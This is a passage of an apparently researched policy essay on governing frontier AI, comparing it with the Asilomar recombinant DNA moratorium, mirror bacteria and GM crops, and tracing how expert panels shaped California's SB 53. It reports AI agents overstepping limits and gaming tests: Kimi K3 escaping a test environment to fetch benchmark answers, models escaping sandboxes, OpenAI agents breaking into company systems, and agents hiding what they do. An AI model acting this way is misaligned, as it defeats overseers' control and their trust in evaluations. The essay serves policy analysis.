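Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to avoid extending what freely available models could do. Constantin reports that in Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

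The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. It looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the tasks. But an attacker who fails can try again, or download a rival model from DeepSeek that scored 85.7% on the same test. Because the model's weights are open, someone could also train the missing material back in.

The model's skill at attacking software probably survived because breaking software takes much the same knowledge as writing it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A model that programs this well can work out much about attacks that it was never taught.

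Narayanan and Kapoor count removing such skills as nonproliferation, which they think usually makes people less safe because defenders lose the skills too. A hospital that tests its own network with the free model gets slightly weaker help. However, Moonshot's removal took little away from the public and did not stop the release, so it was worth doing to slow down careless attackers, though defenders can't rely on it.

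### Liability and insurance

Companies take more care if they have to pay for the harm they cause. A carmaker that expects to compensate the victims of faulty brakes has a reason to test the brakes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who think liability is a better fit for AI than rules that require regulators to know the risks in advance, but also see problems with it. Fear of lawsuits can keep useful products off the market, and victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm. For example, if hackers shut down a power station using four different models and a lot of their own skill, a court may never learn which model mattered.

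Insurance helps compensate victims even when the company responsible cannot afford to. Insurers can also reward precautions, for example by charging less for a building with sprinklers.

Liability and insurance both work badly when a loss exceeds what anyone could pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and could remove the danger for $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so for society, the precaution is well worth its cost. But the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion and skipping the precaution saves it money. If the law made it buy another $150 billion of insurance, the developer and its insurer would together have $200 billion at stake and an expected loss of $2 billion. The precaution would then be worth paying for, provided the insurer could tell whether the developer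 had taken it.

Finding an insurer for such a policy would be difficult. Insurers can afford to cover house fires because few houses burn down in the same year, but a faulty AI model might fail for thousands of customers in the same week. A government can promise to cover the largest losses, but then taxpayers bear the risk and the developer has less reason to be careful. Liability and insurance are useful against the accidents Jackson expects, but they can do almost nothing about extinction, because no one would be alive to bring a claim.

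### Harm from which nobody recovers

The main objection to resilience is that nobody could learn from the mistake after human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Regulators could improve the rules after the flash crash because they were still alive and in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience also includes defences that prevent disasters. An AI system that escaped human control would still have to break into computers or obtain materials, so defences against criminals would hamper it too. This is a good answer if the system is about as capable as a skilled criminal, but a poor one if it could outwit every defender. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that such a system is a realistic prospect, and they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

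In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no single scale of intelligence exists on which we could place a mouse, a person and a machine. They think safety depends instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always increased by using tools. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who use AI, except in tasks that depend on speed, such as chess. They think chance limits how well anyone can do in many other tasks, and that people are already close to the limit. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

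A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, points out that an ability with many dimensions can still be compared, since people are clearly more intelligent than mice. It also objects that comparing AI with "people plus AI" makes the claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. The chess champion Garry Kasparov maintained for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer, but since about 2013 adding the person has not helped. Speed also does not explain AI's success at predicting protein shapes, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%.

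On this point, what AI can do in late 2026 supports the critics. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, and AI has since settled more famous problems. People were evidently nowhere near the limit in mathematics. Anthropic reports that AI systems' scores on one test of finding software flaws rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The prediction about persuasion is harder to judge because it covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which AI persuades people to give to charity, for example, since people often do that willingly. Their prediction could therefore be true despite a lot of evidence that AI is very persuasive.

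Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate capability from power, since proving theorems is still a long way from running a country. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect people to stay in control because organisations won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. But Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, although nobody had given it access. A model that recognises tests could also behave well until it had more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly by examining the inside of the model. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to hand over power quickly.

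None of the 2026 escapes came close to a takeover, so they don't show that extinction is likely. But calling superintelligence incoherent does not rule it out, and people who take the possibility seriously have good reason to want some restrictions as well as resilience.

### Measures that both sides accept

Restrictions can make resilience more effective. If a company tests a model for three months before releasing it and lets software maintainers use it during that time, the maintainers have three months to repair flaws before attackers can use the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before release could help defenders in this way. The extra time helps only if someone has paid the maintainers to do the repairs.

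Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay sorts resilience measures into four groups, three of which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be. One protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. Another builds knowledge through research on risks, openness from developers and more technical experts in government. The third consists of direct defences, including early warnings, incident reports and help for software developers using AI to protect their programs. In 2026 they added that both sides also support audits and safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they test models for safety. Much of this also appears in Casper and colleagues' list of goals, Amodei's proposed law and Burnham's Manchester Compact. Supporters of a moratorium need the same information to decide when to end it.

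As of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had yet to see concrete measures from the US federal government, even on the points that both sides accept. They blame slow American policymaking. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to work together, while a president can restrict a company with one order.

The fourth group of measures divides the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition, more open-weight models and several regulators instead of one, so that no company or agency controls AI. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a government would have to change course before the dangerous release. It could set a threshold in advance, such as a score on a hacking or biology test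 above which developers may not publish a model's weights. According to Mozilla, the US government had debated banning open-weight models and decided against it by September 2026.

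## What earlier scientific calls for restraint achieved

In the early 1970s, biologists feared that dangerous bacteria might escape from their laboratories and be impossible to recall, as open-weight models are once released. They stopped some of their own experiments, and people who want AI developers to hold back have since cited them. Two later cases are also useful comparisons: mirror bacteria, which nobody has built yet, and genetically modified crops, which some countries allow and others ban.

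### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer class about a plan to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was horrified because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might carry a cancer gene from person to person. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Pollack contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Mertz gave it up, and Berg suspended that line of work.

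The technique soon became much easier. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen put recombinant DNA carrying antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it multiplied. When Boyer described this at a conference, scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg.

The evidence of danger was thin. Blood tests in Berg's laboratory found antibodies to SV40 in everyone who worked there, so the virus could evidently reach people, but nobody had fallen ill. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", but asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability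 to make toxins, and the other joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They accepted that some worthwhile research would be delayed or might never happen.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with precautions to match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench to working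 behind airlocks and showering on the way out. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. The participants expected to relax the precautions as they learned more.

The compromise was also much easier to accept because they could use bacteria that can hardly live outside a laboratory. For some of the riskier experiments, the later US guidelines required strains of which, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the open. Researchers who switched to such a strain could still do the experiment.

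The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued these guidelines in the summer of 1976. It funded the vast majority of projects in the field and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke the rules. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines and that most companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced several bills, including one to stop all the research until the risk had been assessed, but none passed. Some states and towns made their own rules.

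Within two years officials had decided that the guidelines were too strict. The struggle to revise them ended in December 1978, as Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. In 1980 the NIH relaxed the precautions for the strain of *E. coli* that researchers used in about 80% of studies, and in 1981 it exempted most work with that strain from the guidelines. Some scientists wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that took NIH money.

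Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that by the twentieth anniversary of the conference, researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented danger to public health, and most of the work was unregulated. The restraint had delayed two kinds of experiment by seven months and made laboratory work more difficult for several years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this record as evidence that careful controls need not sacrifice progress. The record supports that claim, but Berg and Singer also accept that the scientists who had seen no risk were right, so the controls probably prevented no disaster. They may still have been a sensible choice in 1974, when nobody could know this.

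### What the biologists left off the agenda

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar conference by excluding the genetic engineering of human beings and the military uses of recombinant DNA from discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who had asked who would decide how to use gene manipulation and on whom. Signer proposed to discuss eugenics and the control of research, and was not invited.

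In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), Lalitha Sundaram quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the scientists had defined the issue as a technical problem so that they could solve it with "a technical fix". *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that the biologists acted out of self-interest, making some visible sacrifices because they feared stricter rules from outside. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes the assumption that scientists may push research as far as they like unless it endangers public health.

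Self-interest doesn't make the precautions any worse. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen because it fears the inspector still has a clean kitchen. The criticism that the agenda was too narrow is more serious. Berg and Singer reply that they chose it deliberately, because time was short and most applications were still speculative. This is a good defence of leaving out gene therapy, which was many years away.

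The Asilomar conference left out money and weapons, though neither was a distant concern. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in the names of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the July letter. Yi reports that Berg knew about the application, and cites the historian Matthew Cobb for the view that Berg feared publicity about it might derail the safety talks. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons while running a large secret programme to make them. A conference of biologists could hardly have stopped that programme, but because Asilomar left weapons out, it is a precedent for preventing accidents and offers very little guidance on preventing deliberate misuse.

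The public later gained some influence. At the end of 1978 the NIH added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one (*Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). Like the 1974 letter, the warning came from people with something to lose. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

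The immune system recognises germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might miss a mirror germ, whose molecules have the reverse shape. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't attack mirror bacteria either. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse summarise the 300-page technical report behind the warning. According to the report, such organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction. No mirror organism exists to test, so scientists inferred all of this from how ordinary cells and isolated mirror molecules behave. In that respect the evidence is no better than Berg's was in 1974, although the possible harm is far greater.

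So far, scientists have halted plans to create mirror life more than any actual work on creating it. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that its creation is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. The 38 scientists asked funders not to pay for attempts to create it, and enforcement so far depends mainly on funders and on researchers' own restraint. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* mentions plans for follow-up meetings, including one at the National University of Singapore, where other scientists could scrutinise the findings and discuss what to do.

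By 2026 hardly anyone was defending the idea of building a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that nearly everyone agreed about this, but it also reports that preventing anyone from building one is proving difficult. According to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict the research, but they first have to decide where the dangerous research begins.

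Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. A mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery that builds proteins in a cell, could produce them cheaply, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. Banning only mirror cells would barely hinder medicine, but it would leave a reckless laboratory with little left to do to make one. Banning the ribosome would be safer but would hinder medicine more. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, describes a similar difficulty with artificial cells in general. They range from chemical mixtures that can't reproduce to things with a genome, and rules that apply only to recognised categories of organism fit them badly.

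### Genetically modified crops

Most of the alarm about genetically modified crops in the 1990s came from environmental groups and consumers, not the scientists developing them. Some of their evidence came from laboratory studies, such as a 1999 finding that monarch caterpillars were more likely to die if they ate leaves dusted with pollen from maize modified to resist insects. Later field studies found that few wild caterpillars would encounter that much pollen. Many Europeans also distrusted official assurances about food after the mad cow crisis.

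Governments used the law to halt modified crops. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 it allowed its members to ban their cultivation, which more than half of them did. Many of these restrictions remain in force. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, finds it paradoxical that countries that keep modified food out accept medicines made with the same techniques. Perhaps this is because a diabetic who injects insulin from modified bacteria gets an obvious benefit, while a shopper gains very little from maize that is easier to grow. Berg and Singer add that regulators set stricter requirements for plants with a few known genetic changes than for conventionally bred plants, which are likely to contain many unknown ones.

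Delayed approval of genetically modified crops may have done much more harm than the 1974 moratorium, if it contributed to as many deaths from malnutrition as ITIF suggests. The best-known delayed crop is golden rice, which scientists announced in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. The Philippines did not approve it for farmers until 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024.

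Defenders of caution reply that regulators caused only part of the delay. The first golden rice contained too little beta-carotene to do much good. A better version followed in 2005, and breeders then had to transfer the trait into local varieties without reducing the harvest. Anyone who estimates the lives lost must also assume that farmers would have planted the crop, families would have eaten it, and vitamin capsules would not have reached the same children. The true number could be far smaller than the published estimates, though it is unlikely to be zero.

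Some opponents also had objections that no safety test could answer. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* notes that some governments contested the intellectual property rights involved. A farmer's fear of having to buy patented seed every year does not rest on a mistaken belief that the seed is toxic. That fear is a reason to change the terms on which companies sell seed, but a weak reason to ban golden rice, whose developers offered it to poor farmers without a licence fee.

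Critics of precaution are right that some of these bans outlasted the evidence for them. American biologists avoided this partly because the people who wrote the NIH's guidelines wanted the research to go ahead, and from 1978 the guidelines included a procedure for revising them. A European minister who lifted a ban on modified maize could expect to anger voters and get little credit for it.

### Why the biologists managed to stop

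In 1974 the field was small enough for its leading researchers to meet in one room, and one agency paid for most of the work. The experiments were easy to describe, so a biologist could tell whether a planned one was on the list. Weakened bacteria soon offered a cheap alternative, and little money was at stake yet. Berg adds that the warning came from the scientists doing the experiments, which won the public's trust, and that they settled the matter before a permanent opposition had formed. In 2004 he doubted that the same method would work for disputes with strong economic interests or deep religious disagreement.

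Events after 1975 give some support to the point about money. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and within a year several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the group kept working with the resulting bacteria after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory around this time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech found a lawful way around the guidelines by building its insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. One breach isn't much evidence, but the same community had obeyed a purely voluntary request three years earlier.

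Three famous cases are not enough to show which of these conditions are essential. The recombinant DNA case met all five, so any of them might have been unnecessary. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, so anyone's restraint in that case remains untested. Governments and campaigners were mostly responsible for the restrictions on crops, so that case shows the harm that prolonged precaution can do but not whether scientists can restrain themselves.

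Other cases are less encouraging. *Trust in Science* compares the 1974 letter with scientists' call for a ban on editing genes that children would inherit. That experiment was also easy to define, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. One lesson researchers draw from it is that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

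The 1974 moratorium shows that scientists can agree to stop promising work when the danger is only conjecture, and that a pause doesn't have to become permanent.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Modified crops, late 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small field | Yes | Yes | No | Few companies, many people |
| Funders with leverage | Yes | Probably | No | Hardly |
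| Definable experiment | Yes | In part | Yes | In part |
| Cheap alternative | Yes | For most purposes | Depends on the crop | Only for some uses |
| Little money at stake | Yes | Yes | No | No |

More than seven times as many people signed the July 2026 letter from AI company employees as attended Asilomar. But only a few companies can train the most capable models, so an agreement among them would need few signatures. Reaching one would be difficult because the companies compete with one another and some are in China. The signatories also asked less of themselves than Berg's group of biologists, who gave up their own experiments until they had met. The AI employees asked their government to prepare for a slowdown and went on working. AI researchers had held their own conference at Asilomar in 2017, which produced 23 principles, as Beard and colleagues record, but no moratorium.

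The NIH could be strict because it wanted knowledge and had no financial stake to protect. An AI company's investors may lose a great deal if the company stops. Governments could gain similar leverage by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers centralised enough to monitor. The proposal would also prohibit some research, since better methods could let people build dangerous models with fewer chips. It cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept such prohibitions. The comparison is strained because Berg's colleagues postponed two kinds of experiment and continued the rest of molecular biology, whereas a ban on research that makes AI more capable would cover much of what AI researchers do.

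It would also be harder to define. An inspector can check whether a training run exceeds a stated amount of computing power, but a dangerous ability may appear in a model that nobody trained for it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was still good at hacking even without training material about cyberattacks.

No one has found an AI equivalent of the weakened bacteria. Biologists could weaken the organism and still run the experiment, but customers pay for an AI system's ability to work alone for hours, and that same ability makes the system hard to contain. Sandboxes are the nearest substitute, and several models escaped from theirs in 2026. For some purposes, a system that can do only one thing, such as predict the shapes of proteins, would provide much of the benefit with far less danger.

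By the middle of 1976 Genentech had raised $100,000 in venture capital, whereas AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. If competition over insulin was enough to make young biologists careless about the rules, a voluntary moratorium on AI would probably not last long.

A legislature can make up for some of these missing conditions. It can give a regulator the power that the NIH had through its grants, and it can define forbidden training runs by their size. It can't order anyone to invent a safe substitute, though it can pay people to look for one. The prospect of safer bacteria allowed the biologists at Asilomar to go back to work, and they called it "an important and encouraging accomplishment" of their meeting.

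## How academic work reaches government

The biologists at Asilomar drew up their own precautions in February 1975, and by the summer of 1976 the agency that funded most of their research had made them conditions of its grants. AI research usually takes a longer route to government. First, a researcher publishes a result or an argument. A scientific assessment panel, which summarises research for governments, then decides whether to include the work in its report. Officials use some of the panel's terms in speeches and draft laws. Finally, a legislature or a minister decides whether to make a rule.

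Findings can lose their qualifications on the way to government. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cited the o3 model's higher score than virologists without mentioning that the test was written. That September, California's legislators cited biological attacks as one reason for a new AI law. The trial with 153 novices, which cast doubt on what such scores mean in a laboratory, came out in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The missing qualification did little harm because the law mostly requires developers to disclose information, but a ban based on the same test score would have been much harder to defend.

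### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known summary of research on AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Britain, the host, asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, says it was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate research for governments since 1988. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each in time for an international AI summit. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find it a permanent home.

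More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on the drafts, but the nominees had no veto. Under the rules the UK government published for the first edition in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair tries to bring the nominees to agreement and, if that fails, decides the text. Nominees who still disagree may have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

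The rules also forbid policy recommendations, so governments with opposite policies can support the same report. A minister who wants to license AI models and another who wants to leave them unregulated can both accept that tests before release have become less reliable. But the choice of subjects also steers policy, because an official who reads only the report won't learn about the risks it omits. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise with the most capable systems, such as loss of control, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition had covered. They left those subjects to others, including a new panel at the United Nations.

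Several contributors to the report disagree strongly about policy. Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, and Arvind Narayanan, one of its senior advisers, want governments to disregard estimates of the probability of extinction. Bengio has called for much stricter precautions than they would accept. Officials therefore have less reason to dismiss the report as the work of one camp. But no contributor has to stand by all of it, because a disclaimer on its opening pages exempts the chair, the writers and the governments.

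### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 experts from all regions of the world to three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Bengio chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's task is to publish a report every year and shorter briefs on urgent issues. These may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The resolution excludes military matters from the panel's work.

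The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers far more ground than Bengio's other report, including farming, schools and the languages that AI handles badly. For example, patients given intravenous antibiotics have been told they had received insecticides because of errors in machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. On catastrophe, the members wrote that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They also listed questions they could not answer, such as how much AI helps terrorists make pathogens. They counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found little evidence about whether any of them work.

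Officials may adopt only part of a panel's framing, as the reception of this report shows. The panel's members took the phrase "evidence dilemma" from Bengio and colleagues, along with the idea that governments may act too early or too late. The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned only about acting too late. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said, according to UN News (2026), and Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) quotes him as adding that "the cost of waiting is rising". Politicians are entitled to choose between the two risks, unlike scientists on a non-prescriptive panel, but people who heard Guterres present the report could easily have thought that the advice came from the scientists.

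Governments had less than a week to read the report before discussing it at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

### The brief on the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The UN panel examined these break-ins in its first brief, released on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. It relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and earlier research.

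In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal its makers did not intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory experiment. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

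The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options for governments to consider, not as recommendations. The panel rightly did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen, because a rate can't be estimated from a single incident. It also refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable, which is close to the weak precautionary principle. Some academics dispute the panel's framing. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, would put the company's conduct first.

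It is too early to tell whether the brief has changed any policy. In November Britain included incident disclosure in its proposed Manchester Compact, but many people had been asking for that well before September.

### Speed, review and independence

The UN panel is the same kind of body as the IPCC and IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity. The two older bodies work much more slowly and give governments a much larger role. The table draws on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* and on the panels' own accounts.

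| | Time between reports | Who comments on drafts | Whether governments approve the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Six to seven years | Experts and governments | Yes, the summary for policymakers |
| IPBES | About three years | Experts and governments | Yes, the summary for policymakers |
| International AI Safety Report | About one year | Outside experts, government nominees, companies and charities | No, the chair decides |
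| UN panel on AI | One year, with briefs in between | Its members, with wider consultation planned after the first report | No |

An AI panel could hardly adopt the IPCC's timetable of about six years. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about a thousandfold in that time, and the report would describe systems no longer in use. But slower bodies have time to collect thousands of comments from outsiders, which catch mistakes, and to have governments approve their summaries. A government that has approved a summary of climate science can't easily claim later that the science is bogus. No government has approved the UN panel's findings on AI, so each remains free to ignore them.

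Countries disagreed about this trade-off when they negotiated the resolution. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel is run and more say in who sits on it. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Nearly everyone wanted the panel to be independent of technology companies, though four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The final resolution does not specify how the panel should make its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member states decides matters such as how to handle conflicts of interest and how experts settle disagreements.

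Government approval causes problems besides delay. Oweke notes that the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and the United States and China, which lead in AI, are already rivals over it. If they had to approve each sentence about loss of control, they might agree on very few. A fast panel whose reports don't need government approval therefore seems better for AI, provided that it corrects its mistakes. The UN panel issued its September brief as an unedited version that it would update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested going further by having working groups report every six months and publish their drafts. Outsiders could then point out errors before the annual report appeared.

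### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers the clearest case of academic work that ended in a law, although Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Bustamante records that it passed the state Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate, in its final form, by 30 to 9. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to shut their models down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could also have held developers liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety.

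Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That month he asked three academics to advise the state on what to do instead. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill, which Bengio had publicly supported.

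The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues relied directly on the first edition of Bengio's international report for the facts about AI's capabilities and risks, so people who had disagreed about the bill could share an account of the evidence. But the two reports were not independent, because both lead writers of the Californian report, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also worked on the 2026 edition of the international report, and Bengio reviewed the Californian draft. An official who finds the same claim in both reports therefore does not have two separate confirmations of it.

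Newsom had asked for evidence, and the experts replied partly by broadening what counts as evidence. They argued that governments should also use historical comparisons, simulations and tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. This example makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear fission and there is no such theory for AI. Their historical cases are more persuasive. Oil companies, for example, knew more than the public about how their products would affect the climate, and independent checks could have brought that knowledge to governments much earlier.

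They took no position on any bill but set out principles for legislators. Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. At first it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both ideas from the vetoed bill. In the months after the report, he and the Assembly added disclosure requirements. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI.

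| What the experts recommended in June 2025 | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety practices and tests | Yes. They publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Developers report harmful incidents | Yes, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers receive protection | Yes, for employees |
| Outsiders assess the risks | Hardly. Developers say whether they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any |
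| Researchers who test models are safe from legal action | No |
| Developers disclose how people use their models | No |
| Thresholds rest on clear goals and change with the technology | In part. The law starts from a fixed amount of computing power |

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists one more duty, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law. SB-53 keeps what Casper and colleagues call process rules from SB 1047 but drops the substantive ones, such as those on liability and shutdown.

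There is good evidence that the experts influenced the law. The governor had commissioned their advice, the disclosure duties came after it, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) writes that the law codifies elements of it. Some of the wording also matches. In a list taken from Bengio's report, Bommasani and colleagues named "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" among the risks for which evidence was growing. The legislature named the same three concerns in the same order, but left out large-scale job losses, which the experts had also listed.

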